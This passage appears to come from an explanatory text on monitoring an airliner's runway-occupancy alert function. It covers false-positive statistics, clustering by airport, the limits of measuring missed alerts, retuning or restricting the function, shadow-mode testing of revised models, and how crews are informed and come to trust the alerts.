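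The errors may not be independent. If they typically came in groups of four, because one shadow affected several flights on the same evening, the standard deviation would double to about 14 and a count of 70 would be much less surprising. The investigation should therefore begin by checking where and when the alerts occurred. But a high count at one airport can occur by chance. With 20 airports of equal size, the expected number of false positives at each would be 2.5, yet there is about a one in four chance that at least one airport would have seven or more. Investigators would need to examine the images from an airport with an unusual count to tell whether there is a cause.

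The imaginary fleet of 50 airliners would take nearly three years to fly 200,000 approaches. A manufacturer could get an answer sooner by combining data from several airlines. It should also check the count more often, with a stricter limit to allow for the repeated checks. The fleet would fly 40,000 approaches in under seven months, and if the false positive rate doubled, those approaches would produce about 20 false positives instead of 10.

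Counting can't do the same for missed alerts, because only two occupied runways are expected in 200,000 approaches. Even if the function detected both, the airline could be 95% confident only that its sensitivity was above 22%. Evidence for sensitivity therefore has to keep coming from staged tests and simulation. A single confirmed miss still deserves a full investigation, because a function that met its 97% sensitivity target would have only about a 6% chance of any miss in that many approaches.

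### Restricting, retuning or withdrawing the function

The best response depends on the cause. Suppose that 30 of the 70 false positives came from one airport at sunset, and the same hangar's shadow appears in the images each time. If such approaches make up 1,000 of the 200,000, switching the function off for them leaves 40 false positives in 199,000 approaches, which is within the limit. The airline gives up very little protection overall, but crews landing there at sunset need to know that the function is off.

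If the false positives are spread across many airports, the manufacturer may have to raise the alert threshold. The function will then miss more occupied runways, and the manufacturer can't measure how many more from service data. If the function only just met its target of detecting 97% of occupied runways before the change, it would then miss that target, and the manufacturer would have to improve the detector as well.

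The number of false positives alone is a weak reason to withdraw the function. If a missed alert is 1,000 times as bad as a needless go-around, 70 false positives do 70 units of harm, while detecting the two real dangers, as the function probably would, prevents nearly 2,000. This estimate leaves out any loss of trust in other alerts and assumes that the function still detects dangers as well as it did in testing. If investigators found a miss they couldn't explain, or evidence that crews had stopped checking the runway, the airline would have a much better reason to switch the function off until the manufacturer understood the problem.

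After any change to the model, the manufacturer has to repeat the tests for both kinds of error, because a network that no longer reacts to one shadow may react to something new. It could then run the new version alongside the old one in service, recording the new version's alerts without sounding them. Analysts could compare the two on the same approaches before any crew heard the new version. They should also count the new version's results separately, because adding them to the old version's would hide any improvement or decline.

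Crews need to know about the fault as soon as the airline has confirmed it, and about the correction when it arrives. A useful notice would tell them that the function had given false alerts at a named airport at sunset, that the manufacturer had changed the software, and what they should do if the false alerts happened again. A notice that said only "The problem has been fixed" would encourage crews to put too much trust in a version that had been used on only a few thousand approaches.

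Trust may not recover just because the function has improved. Based on earlier results, *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* predicts that people who start with unreliable automation will trust it less over time even as its reliability rises. It also suggests that their actual dependence on the automation might follow its reliability more closely than their trust does. These are hypotheses, and a pilot would have much less experience with the runway function than a participant gets with automation in an experiment. At the target rate, she would get one false alert every ten years, so she could hardly notice the improvement. The airline would have to show her the evidence, then check in the simulator and the flight data whether she and her colleagues responded to the next alert.
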